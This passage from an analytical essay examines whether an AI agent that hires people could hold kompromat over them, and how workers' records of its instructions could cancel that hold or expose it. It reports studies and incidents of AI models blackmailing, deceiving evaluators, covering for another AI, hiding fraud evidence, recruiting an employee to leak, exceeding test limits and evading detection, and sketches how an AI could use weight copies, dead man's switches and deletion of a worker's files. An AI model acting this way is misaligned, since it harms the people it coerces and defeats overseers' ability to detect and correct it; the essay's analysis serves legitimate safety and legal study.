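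Like the driver, the model was a subordinate with evidence against a superior who was about to get rid of it. It declared what it knew but had no keeper, so Johnson's secret would have been safe if he had shut the model down before it sent anything. An AI principal would be in the opposite position, holding information about the people under it. The study shows that models would use a secret they came across, which is some evidence that they would also use one about a person working for them. It doesn't show that they would set out to collect such secrets.

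Critics objected that the scenario left the model few other options. The researchers agreed that they had pushed it towards a choice between failing and doing harm, and that placing the affair so close to the shutdown might have made it look like a detail the model was supposed to use. They replied that similar situations could arise in practice, and would become more likely as companies gave AI agents more information and freedom to act. That is a fair answer to the charge that the test is irrelevant, but the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

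In a later experiment, giving models an acceptable way out removed most of their misbehaviour, but not all of it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused, on moral grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The researchers told the judges that developers would use a verdict of "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. Five Claude models gave the wrong verdict in 62 to 86 per cent of their answers. When the researchers let them decline to give a verdict, the figure fell to 27 per cent or less. Giving a false verdict is much milder than blackmail, so these rates can't be applied to blackmail.

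### What later models did

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the original test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. The company blamed the earlier behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself.

A perfect score could also mean that a model recognises the test, which has been famous since 2025. Researchers can sometimes find and suppress the activity inside a model that goes with recognising a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. The result shows that a model can score zero and still be capable of blackmail. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, which covers slightly newer models.

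In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for other kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces where an AI auditor played the people. In one transcript, a company director asks Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to help her win a colleague's vote. Gemini finds a restricted personnel file about the colleague's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate, then drafts a message that he would understand as a threat but anyone else would take for a remark about teamwork.

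Gemini was a good accomplice to the blackmailer here. Someone who obtained only the message would have trouble proving it was a threat. Gemini's explanation to the director of why the wording was deniable was stronger evidence, and she would have had it in writing.

In another scenario, a founder called Marcus is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 without telling his investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading figure at his request and later deleted the line recording the payment. In a different run, it also sent the figure, but then found stronger evidence of fraud and told the lawyer handling the closure. After Marcus ordered it to stop, it warned the investors as well. It did not threaten him first, so he had no chance to bargain for its silence.

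In 119 of 260 runs, models created or altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against Marcus. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. An employee whose insurance file consists of records on company computers would therefore be wise to keep a copy where the company's AI agents can't reach it.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as typical. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing, so a low rate may only mean that they did not find a version that would have made a particular model fail. They present the results as early warning signs.

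### An AI that worked through an employee

One of the 2026 scenarios tested whether an AI would get a person to act for it. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas finds old test results suggesting the company is about to publish a false claim about the safety of a new model. It raises the matter with the team's leader, then with the company's leadership, who say they have looked into its concerns and are confident in the result.

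Atlas accepts this at first. Then the company releases the model, the person in charge of the tests resigns, and the old results disappear. Atlas tries to email an outside audit team, but the system blocks the message. In its private reasoning, it considers which employees might help and picks Jenny, a junior researcher it judges to be scared but possibly willing.

Over the following days Atlas gives Jenny a link to the evidence, warns her that the link may soon stop working, and tells her that researchers at other companies are relying on the false claim. It says it won't ask her to sacrifice her career. When she asks for help with the wording, it drafts a question that will pass for ordinary scientific curiosity, and she posts the question in a channel shared with the other companies.

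Atlas never threatened or paid Jenny, and its concern was legitimate. It persuaded her with evidence and reasons, and by making the step look small. An AI auditor played Jenny, so the experiment shows what the model would try, but not whether a real employee would go along with it. Because the auditor's instructions forbade it to suggest leaking, the idea of using her came from the model.

The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching. In 260 runs of the same scenario, they counted 9 cases in which a model itself leaked confidential material.

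Two other runs concern the records the person would be left with. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist, then told Jenny to delete their conversation and not to admit she was involved. An AI principal that gave such an order would be asking its accomplice to destroy her own insurance file. In the other, Jenny asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a record of what it had seen. It refused, saying this would be using her to keep alive a matter it had agreed to drop.

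### Services through which AI agents hire people

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and agents search the profiles and assign work through a software interface. Workers receive payment afterwards in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency. According to Sify, no human manager has to be involved.

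The driver's boss gives her orders only aloud, but an AI agent on such a service sends the details of a task as data. A worker can photograph them if they appear on a screen, and a cryptocurrency payment normally leaves a trace on a public ledger. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agent is usually working for a company or developer who connected it to the platform. A worker therefore can't easily tell whether a strange request came from that customer or from the agent itself.

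Hiring someone in this way could also create kompromat without any effort. If an agent persuaded a worker to do something illegal, its messages and the payment would prove what the worker had done. But the worker would have the same messages, so each side would have leverage over the other from the first job, provided that the agent or its operator had anything to fear from exposure.

The site seems to have produced little real work, at least at first. When it claimed more than 70,000 registered people, researchers found only 83 visible profiles, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. A $40 job collecting a parcel drew 30 applicants but remained undone. A reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests.

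By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, though these are a poor measure of how many people work there. JURIST's commentator, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity. The company says on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it is now running live projects, including data collection for AI and robotics firms and a laundromat managed by an AI.

No worker is known to have published an agent's instructions in order to expose it. Most of the advertised tasks were ordinary errands, such as collecting a package or visiting a restaurant, so workers had little reason to.

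### An attack on a software maintainer

The best-known case of an AI agent attacking a real person involved a blog post, not a secret or a hired worker. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib's code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh turned it down. The agent, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

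Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The attempt was weak because the agent published its accusations immediately and so, like Khadija Ismayilova's blackmailer, had no threat left to make.

Shambaugh responded by publishing the exchange on his own blog. Anyone could check his account, because the rejected code and the agent's reply were already public. The originals soon proved useful again when Shambaugh complained in a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that an Ars Technica article about the incident attributed to him things he had never said. The outlet admitted that someone had used AI to fabricate the quotations.

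Publishing the exchange exposed what the agent had done but not who was responsible. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to another of Shambaugh's posts, copied on Longterm Wiki. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The publicity did not stop the agent at once, as the operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

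A more capable agent tried to pressure another maintainer that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to Scientific American, the agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve malicious code.

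This is closer to what an AI principal would need to do than the attack on Shambaugh was. The agent looked for someone whose help it needed, studied the people involved and hid what it was. There is no report that it found or used compromising information about any of them, but such research might uncover some, and the 2025 tests suggest that at least some models would have used it.

### How long it took anyone to notice

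Shambaugh knew about the attack on him almost immediately, because the agent sent him the link. Other unintended actions have gone unnoticed for weeks or months.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company discovered the tip on 28 September.

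The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They had held the whole message for more than eleven weeks, but the model had left the name and contact fields empty, and nothing in the message identified Claude as its author. Anthropic's records linked the message to Claude, and people hired by an AI principal would not normally have that kind of evidence when they tried to expose it.

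Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), together with cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or got around fees and access restrictions. It called the real-world impact minimal and said that in most cases Claude had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. It thought the tip was probably example text that Claude had produced for its task, without meaning to mislead the police. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

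Anthropic took about seven months to find an earlier incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security exercise. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but an error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of such exercises that summer and missed the incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems.

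Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 2026 experiment is a reason for caution about using Claude to check on Claude, because the models in it sometimes gave false verdicts to cover for an AI whose objection they shared. There is no evidence that the reviewer did so here.

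A developer that knows about an incident may also keep it to itself. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies by guessing during a security test. Bot Mutiny, citing a September article in The Verge, reports that Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said the model had stopped each time.

In all these cases except Shambaugh's, the evidence was in the developer's or tester's logs. A person hired by an AI would see its instructions when they arrived. But a worker on a site like RentAHuman expects instructions from an AI, and might notice nothing unusual until asked to do something plainly wrong.

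## Whether recording an AI's instructions would cancel its hold or expose it

Suppose an AI agent hires a courier through a website and pays him for a few ordinary errands. It then has him collect a box of laptops, which he realises are stolen. When he tries to quit, the agent threatens to send photographs of him carrying the box to the police. He has kept a copy of every instruction it gave him.

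The accomplice can cancel the agent's hold over him just by using his copies of its instructions to make it expect trouble if it carries out its threat. Exposing the agent takes more, because he has to hand the copies over while he still has something to lose, and somebody has to believe them.

### Making the threat too costly to carry out

If the agent sends the photographs, its only gain is that other workers see what happens to people who quit. Say this extra obedience is worth 5 to the agent, and exposure would cost it 50. If the courier responds by publishing his copies, and *p* is the chance that people who can act believe him, then sending the photographs is worth

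5 − 50*p*,

which is zero when *p* is 10 per cent. Above that, the agent loses by carrying out its threat. The figures are invented, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. Where exposure would cost ten times what the threat gains, even rather weak evidence can protect the courier, provided he has told the agent about it.

An agent with more workers to impress would take a bigger risk. If the extra obedience were worth 20, the threshold would be 40 per cent. The courier might also decide not to publish his copies, because they show that he collected stolen goods. If there were only an even chance that he would publish them, the original threshold would double to 20 per cent.

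The subject of the kompromat also matters. Police who receive photographs of the courier with the laptops will want to know who sent him and who took the pictures, so kompromat about work done for the agent can lead them to the agent. If that inquiry alone had a 6 per cent chance of exposing the agent, the courier's copies would need to add only four points. Kompromat about his earlier life, such as an old affair, contains no trace of the agent, so his copies would have to account for the whole 10 per cent. A copy of the threat itself would then be his most useful record, because it connects the agent to the secret. The executive's affair in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test was a secret of this kind.

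The courier has to work out for himself how much the agent could lose. If he doesn't, he may keep obeying a threat that it would never carry out. The calculation also assumes that the agent wants to keep running and weighs the consequences sensibly before releasing the photographs, which it would not be doing if it had already scheduled their release.

### Getting a worker to report

Suppose the police have a 20 per cent chance of catching the courier if he says nothing, and the penalty is 10. His expected penalty for silence is therefore 2. Reporting the agent brings a penalty of 1 if prosecutors give him leniency and 10 if they don't.

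If he can offer only his word, he might have a 30 per cent chance of leniency. His expected loss from reporting is then 7.3, so he stays silent. If his copies raise that chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1.9 and he reports. That is barely enough, because he needs a chance above 89 per cent. A written promise of leniency from a prosecutor might do more to change his mind than collecting screenshots for another month.

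The agent can change his mind back by finding something else to hold over him. If it has an unrelated secret whose release would do him 3 units of harm, reporting the agent would do him 4.9 units of harm, because an agent he has already reported has no reason to keep the secret. He would report it only if he were about 97 per cent sure that someone would cut the agent off before it released the secret.

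| Situation | Cost of silence | Cost of reporting | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies of the instructions | 2 | 7.3 | Stays silent |
| Copies | 2 | 1.9 | Reports |
| Copies, and the agent has unrelated kompromat | 2 | 4.9 | Stays silent |
| The same, but a 50 per cent chance of being caught | 5 | 4.9 | Reports |

Other workers could create the situation in the last row. If the agent has 20 workers and each has a 5 per cent chance of informing on it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The chance that at least one of the courier's 19 co-workers does is 62 per cent. If any informer would lead the police to everyone, the courier's expected loss from staying silent would be at least 6.2, and he would do better to report first.

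The agent can prevent this race by keeping its workers ignorant of each other. The 64 per cent also depends on the workers deciding independently. Suppose something they have in common, such as a belief that the police would laugh at them, has an even chance of silencing them all. If it doesn't, each has a 10 per cent chance of informing. Each worker still informs 5 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that anyone does falls to 44 per cent. An agent that chose people with similar secrets, under the same unsympathetic police force, would reduce it further.

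### What changes when the boss is an AI

A human boss fears prison, which usually requires a trial. An exposed AI could lose its access to accounts and computers, or its existence in its present form if the developer shuts it down or retrains it. A developer can do any of these within hours, on evidence that would never convict a person. That helps the courier, because fewer people have to believe him. But if people respond by closing one account, and the agent opens another the next day, its loss from exposure might be only 5, and it would never lose more than it gained by carrying out its threat.

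**Surviving copies** of the AI favour the AI in both calculations. If its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are also on a machine that the developer doesn't control, the AI loses less when the original is shut down, and a copy could still release the kompromat. Even without a copy, an AI boss could set up its own dead man's switch by leaving the photographs with a program that sends them out when the AI stops checking in.

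Some workers may not know that their employer is an AI, which mainly makes exposure less likely. A courier would describe a man called Dave who only ever wrote messages, the police would look for Dave, and nobody would tell the developer. This weakens the courier's counter-leverage less, because the agent's decision depends on its own estimate of whether investigators would discover that Dave was an AI.

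**Access to the worker's devices** is probably the AI agent's greatest advantage. If he has installed its app, or keeps his copies of its instructions in an online account it can open, it could find and delete them. It could also answer a dead man's switch in his name, keeping the file closed after something had happened to him. A human boss would have to steal his phone to do this. The worker can protect himself by photographing the screen with an old camera and giving the memory card to a friend in person.

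An agent that can **fabricate evidence** can invent convincing kompromat even if the courier has done nothing wrong, and can replace any secret that stops working. It could also produce false messages that make him look like a forger. But the more people know about such fakes, the easier it is for him to deny what the agent releases. Denial helps him most when the kompromat is a single video of something private, and it will do little to persuade police who find his fingerprints on a stolen laptop.

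Two further differences help the worker. An AI without a body has to hire someone to hurt him, and that person would then have evidence of a worse crime. Investigators can also run the same model again, which they can't do with a human boss. If the developer gives it his recorded conversation and it produces the same kind of threat, that supports his story but doesn't prove it, because he might have written the first half of the conversation himself to provoke such a reply.

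### Whether needing people is a weak point

Writers on AI risk disagree about how much needing human help would hold an AI back. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI bribing or persuading someone who has no idea an AI is involved to mix proteins in a beaker. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, from the same year, Holden Karnofsky expects AIs without bodies to recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. Both writers treat the need for human help as an obstacle that a capable AI could overcome.

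Research on how people seize power gives more weight to an AI's need for human help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, similarly argues that states and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. Both papers mostly concern what happens once institutions stop needing people, but by the same reasoning, an AI that still needs people is still subject to this check.

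The disagreement depends largely on what the helpers know. Yudkowsky's helper doesn't know the work is wrong, so he has nothing to report and can't be blackmailed over it. An AI that relies on blackmail needs helpers who do know, and any of them could inform on it. The number of helpers matters too. With the 5 per cent figure used above, an AI that needs one knowing helper will probably avoid exposure, while one that needs 20 probably won't.

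Karnofsky and Yudkowsky are more likely to be right about short plans made of innocent-looking steps, and the other side about long projects that need many people to break the law. Neither side has much direct evidence so far.

### From a message to an account

To expose the agent, the courier must show that a message came from a particular account, that a particular model was writing for that account, and that the model was not simply following its operator's instructions.

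When a company's server sends an email, it usually adds a DKIM signature, which it calculates from the message and a secret key. The company publishes a matching key that anyone with the original email can use to check that nobody has altered the signed parts. Mail companies adopted these signatures to fight spam, but they also work on leaked mail. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2018) point out in *The Undeniable Truth* that the signatures let readers verify many of the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, after WikiLeaks published them.

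The courier should therefore save the original email, because a screenshot doesn't include the DKIM signature. The signature shows which company's server sent the message, but not whether a person or a program wrote it. Such signatures might also become less useful. *KeyForge* (2019) proposes a kind that anyone can forge after a certain time, so that it would no longer prove stolen mail is genuine.

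Signal and WhatsApp already use a version of this idea. The two phones in a conversation share the secret that authenticates each message. The courier can tell that a message came from the agent's account, because the only other phone that could have produced it is his own. Nobody else can rule out that he produced it himself, a property cryptographers call deniability.

*Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) describes a way around this deniability. Many processors have a sealed area that other software on the device cannot alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement about what a program running there produced. If the courier received his messages through such a program, the signed statement would show that the agent's account sent them. Anyone who trusted the processor's maker could check the statement, and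 the agent would notice nothing different. Gunn and his colleagues built a working version for Signal on an Intel processor.

They also designed a defence, in which the sender's software won't communicate until the other device proves that it isn't collecting this kind of evidence. The defence fails against someone who can add hardware to the device. Few couriers could carry out the attack or add the hardware, so both matter more for an investigator who gives a cooperating worker a specially prepared phone.

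In practice, courts rarely ask for such proof. Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan (2025), in *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, examined 140 Swiss cases with WhatsApp conversations in evidence. Only two involved a challenge to whether the messages were genuine, and the judges accepted the evidence every time. An American study they describe found that nobody argued cryptographic deniability in any of 228 cases. They add that Signal is less deniable than its mathematics suggests, because its server normally checks who is sending a message.

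A defendant can do better by showing how messages can be faked. *Cryptographic Deniability* reports a survey of 1,200 people. According to Collins and colleagues, participants acted as jurors and saw a screenshot of a Signal conversation that suggested a politician had taken a bribe. When the defence merely called it fake, 71 per cent voted to convict. At most 26 per cent did so when experts explained deniability or the participants learned of a tool for editing messages. Anyone defending the agent's operator would have good reason to bring such a tool to court.

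Instructions on a website raise the same difficulty. Browsers protect their connections with TLS, which also gives both ends the same secret, so the courier could have forged a saved session. Gunn and colleagues therefore class TLS as deniable too. Tools such as TLSNotary address this by having another computer join the connection and hold half of the secret, so that the courier cannot fake the website's replies. The other computer then signs a record of those replies. The courier has to set this up before he opens the page, which he is unlikely to do until he distrusts his employer.

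### From an account to a model and its operator

If the courier proves that the account sent the message, the next step is to learn which model wrote it. What the agent says about itself is poor evidence, because it may be lying or mistaken. The best evidence is usually in the logs of the company that runs the model, which can show the exact text, the time, the customer's account and everything the customer had told the model to do.

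Companies don't keep such logs forever. For customers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI has by default deleted them after 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Under a 30-day rule, a customer's log of the same message would have been gone by then.

An insurance file therefore gets harder to confirm as it ages. A courier who hides his copies for six months to protect himself may find that the logs needed to confirm them no longer exist. A court can order a company to keep its records, as a judge ordered OpenAI to do in May 2025 during *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, but the order can't bring back what the company has already deleted.

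Some agents leave no such logs, because anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, without any company watching. An operator can also split the logs among several companies, as the operator behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh did.

The last step distinguishes an AI boss from a criminal giving orders through an AI. If the operator's instructions read "find someone to collect the laptops and frighten him if he quits", the courier's real boss is a person. If they read "arrange deliveries cheaply", the AI may have decided on its own to recruit and threaten him. The courier never sees these instructions, and the operator, who does, has an obvious reason to blame the AI whether or not it was responsible.

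If the courier had an 80 per cent chance of establishing each of the three steps, he would establish all of them 51 per cent of the time, far above the 10 per cent that makes the agent's threat unprofitable. At 40 per cent each, the figure is only 6 per cent. But stopping the agent doesn't require all three steps, because a company that knows which account sent the threats can suspend that account without knowing whose idea they were. The courier is therefore more likely to cancel the agent's hold than to prove the whole story.

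### Real evidence that people dismiss as fake

Because deepfakes exist, guilty people can call genuine evidence fabricated, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes a military commander who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned his voice. He may benefit even if the judges don't believe him, because the claim can delay the case and force both sides to pay for experts.

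People are poor at telling whether such a claim is true. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, judged whether 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text were genuine. They did slightly worse than chance overall, and were too ready to accept fake images and audio and to dismiss genuine video and text. Legal training made no difference. The tendency to dismiss genuine text would hurt the courier, since most of his evidence is written.

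Listeners did better in an online game that Müller and Choong ran for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). The 1,768 players judged whether recorded voices were real. They recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That is plausible, but some of the real clips came from collections newer than the 2021 study and may have been harder to judge.

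An automatic detector in the same study was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but only 83.7 per cent of the time on voices from one of the newer kinds of system. A driver who had secretly taped a human boss could use such a detector to support his recording, but it would not help the courier. The agent's voice on the telephone is synthetic to begin with, so even an excellent detector would only confirm that an AI had made the sounds on his recording, and he could have made the same sounds with a voice program at home. With an AI boss, the dispute is about which system produced the words, and only records of where they came from can settle it.

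Experiments suggest that politicians can keep some support by falsely denying a scandal. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* describes a study in which 44 per cent of people who had read about a politician's scandal said they would not support the politician. This fell to between 32 and 34 per cent when the politician falsely claimed the story was misinformation. Such claims mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video.

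*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find an effect for video. In the study, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the clip.

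The comparison with an apology may make the effect look larger, because an apology admits the offence. Grohmann and colleagues found that only about a sixth of the advantage was linked to people doubting the video. The rest may reflect how weak an apology looks. An AI's operator who denied everything would gain from the doubt, but perhaps not from looking like a strong leader.

Together, the experiments suggest that the courier should keep more than text if he can. They don't measure what happens when someone produces server records alongside the message, and those records would probably decide a serious case.

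### American rules on AI-made evidence

US federal courts have no special rule for deepfakes. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the courier needs to offer only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that his copies are what he says they are. His testimony that he received the messages would normally be enough to get them admitted, though the jury could still disbelieve him.

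The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes for the federal courts, has drafted a stricter test in case judges come to need it. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence of this. If that party succeeds, the person offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, a witness's word will not ordinarily meet this standard, because an honest witness may have been fooled.

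That would put more weight on how the courier had stored his evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support a challenge, including missing file data, the absence of the original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and known use of AI tools by the person offering it. An insurance file copied onto a memory stick, hidden in a friend's drawer and stripped of identifying details could have most of these defects, so the precautions that keep it safe from the boss can make it easier to attack in court.

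The courier can reduce this problem by keeping the phone that received the messages. He can also calculate a digital fingerprint of each file on the day he makes it and register it with a timestamping service. If the file matches the fingerprint years later, nobody has changed it since. This rules out the accusation that he made it up after his arrest, though it doesn't show that the file was genuine on the first day.

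Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but prosecutors who have read about the case will probably look harder at a courier who offers convincing files and wants leniency.

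The draft rule may never take effect. The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose it yet, partly because few courts had faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had seen someone challenge evidence as a deepfake. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. When the committee heard from experts that October, a policy lawyer from OpenAI said she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images.

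Another proposal, Rule 707, would apply the standards for expert witnesses to some AI output offered without an expert, such as a program's judgment that two artworks are similar. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee overseeing the advisory committee sent the proposal back for more study in June. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the whole project. Even if adopted, the rule probably wouldn't cover the courier's copies, because he offers them to show that the agent gave an order, not that it reasoned reliably.

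Canada has chosen guidance for judges instead of a new rule. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that judges should neither accept a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. She cites a 2025 Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, where the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police camera footage. The result would be the same under the American draft, so in both countries the agent's defenders would need some evidence of forgery.

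### Who would take the report and protect the reporter

Recent whistleblower laws for AI mostly protect employees who learn that an AI company is hiding a danger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it does not protect a courier whom the model hired through a website.

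The Act requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public, including him, can report critical safety incidents. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The theft of a few laptops would probably not qualify, even if the agent behind it were a sign of something worse.

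Other laws cover more people. New York's general whistleblower law has covered many independent contractors since 2022. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects self-employed people who learn of a breach through their work, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects people who help with a report in a work-related context, which might include a colleague who keeps the file but probably not the courier's friend.

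Even if the courier counts as a contractor, it may be unclear whose contractor he is. The website's operator might say it only introduced him to a customer, the customer might say its agent acted without permission, and the developer might say it never dealt with him.

A more basic problem is that these laws forbid an employer to sack, demote or sue someone for reporting, whereas the courier is afraid that the agent will release a secret and that the police will charge him over the laptops. No court can order an escaped AI to pay him damages, and protection from retaliation does not make him immune from prosecution. In the calculation above, the laws do little to reduce either the 10 units he loses without leniency or the 3 units from unrelated kompromat.

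Only a prosecutor can offer the courier the leniency he needs, but the company running the model has the logs and can stop the agent soonest. The company may also prefer to handle the matter quietly. So the courier would do well to have a lawyer ask the prosecutor for a deal before he says anything about the laptops, and to have the prosecutor tell the company to preserve its logs the same day.
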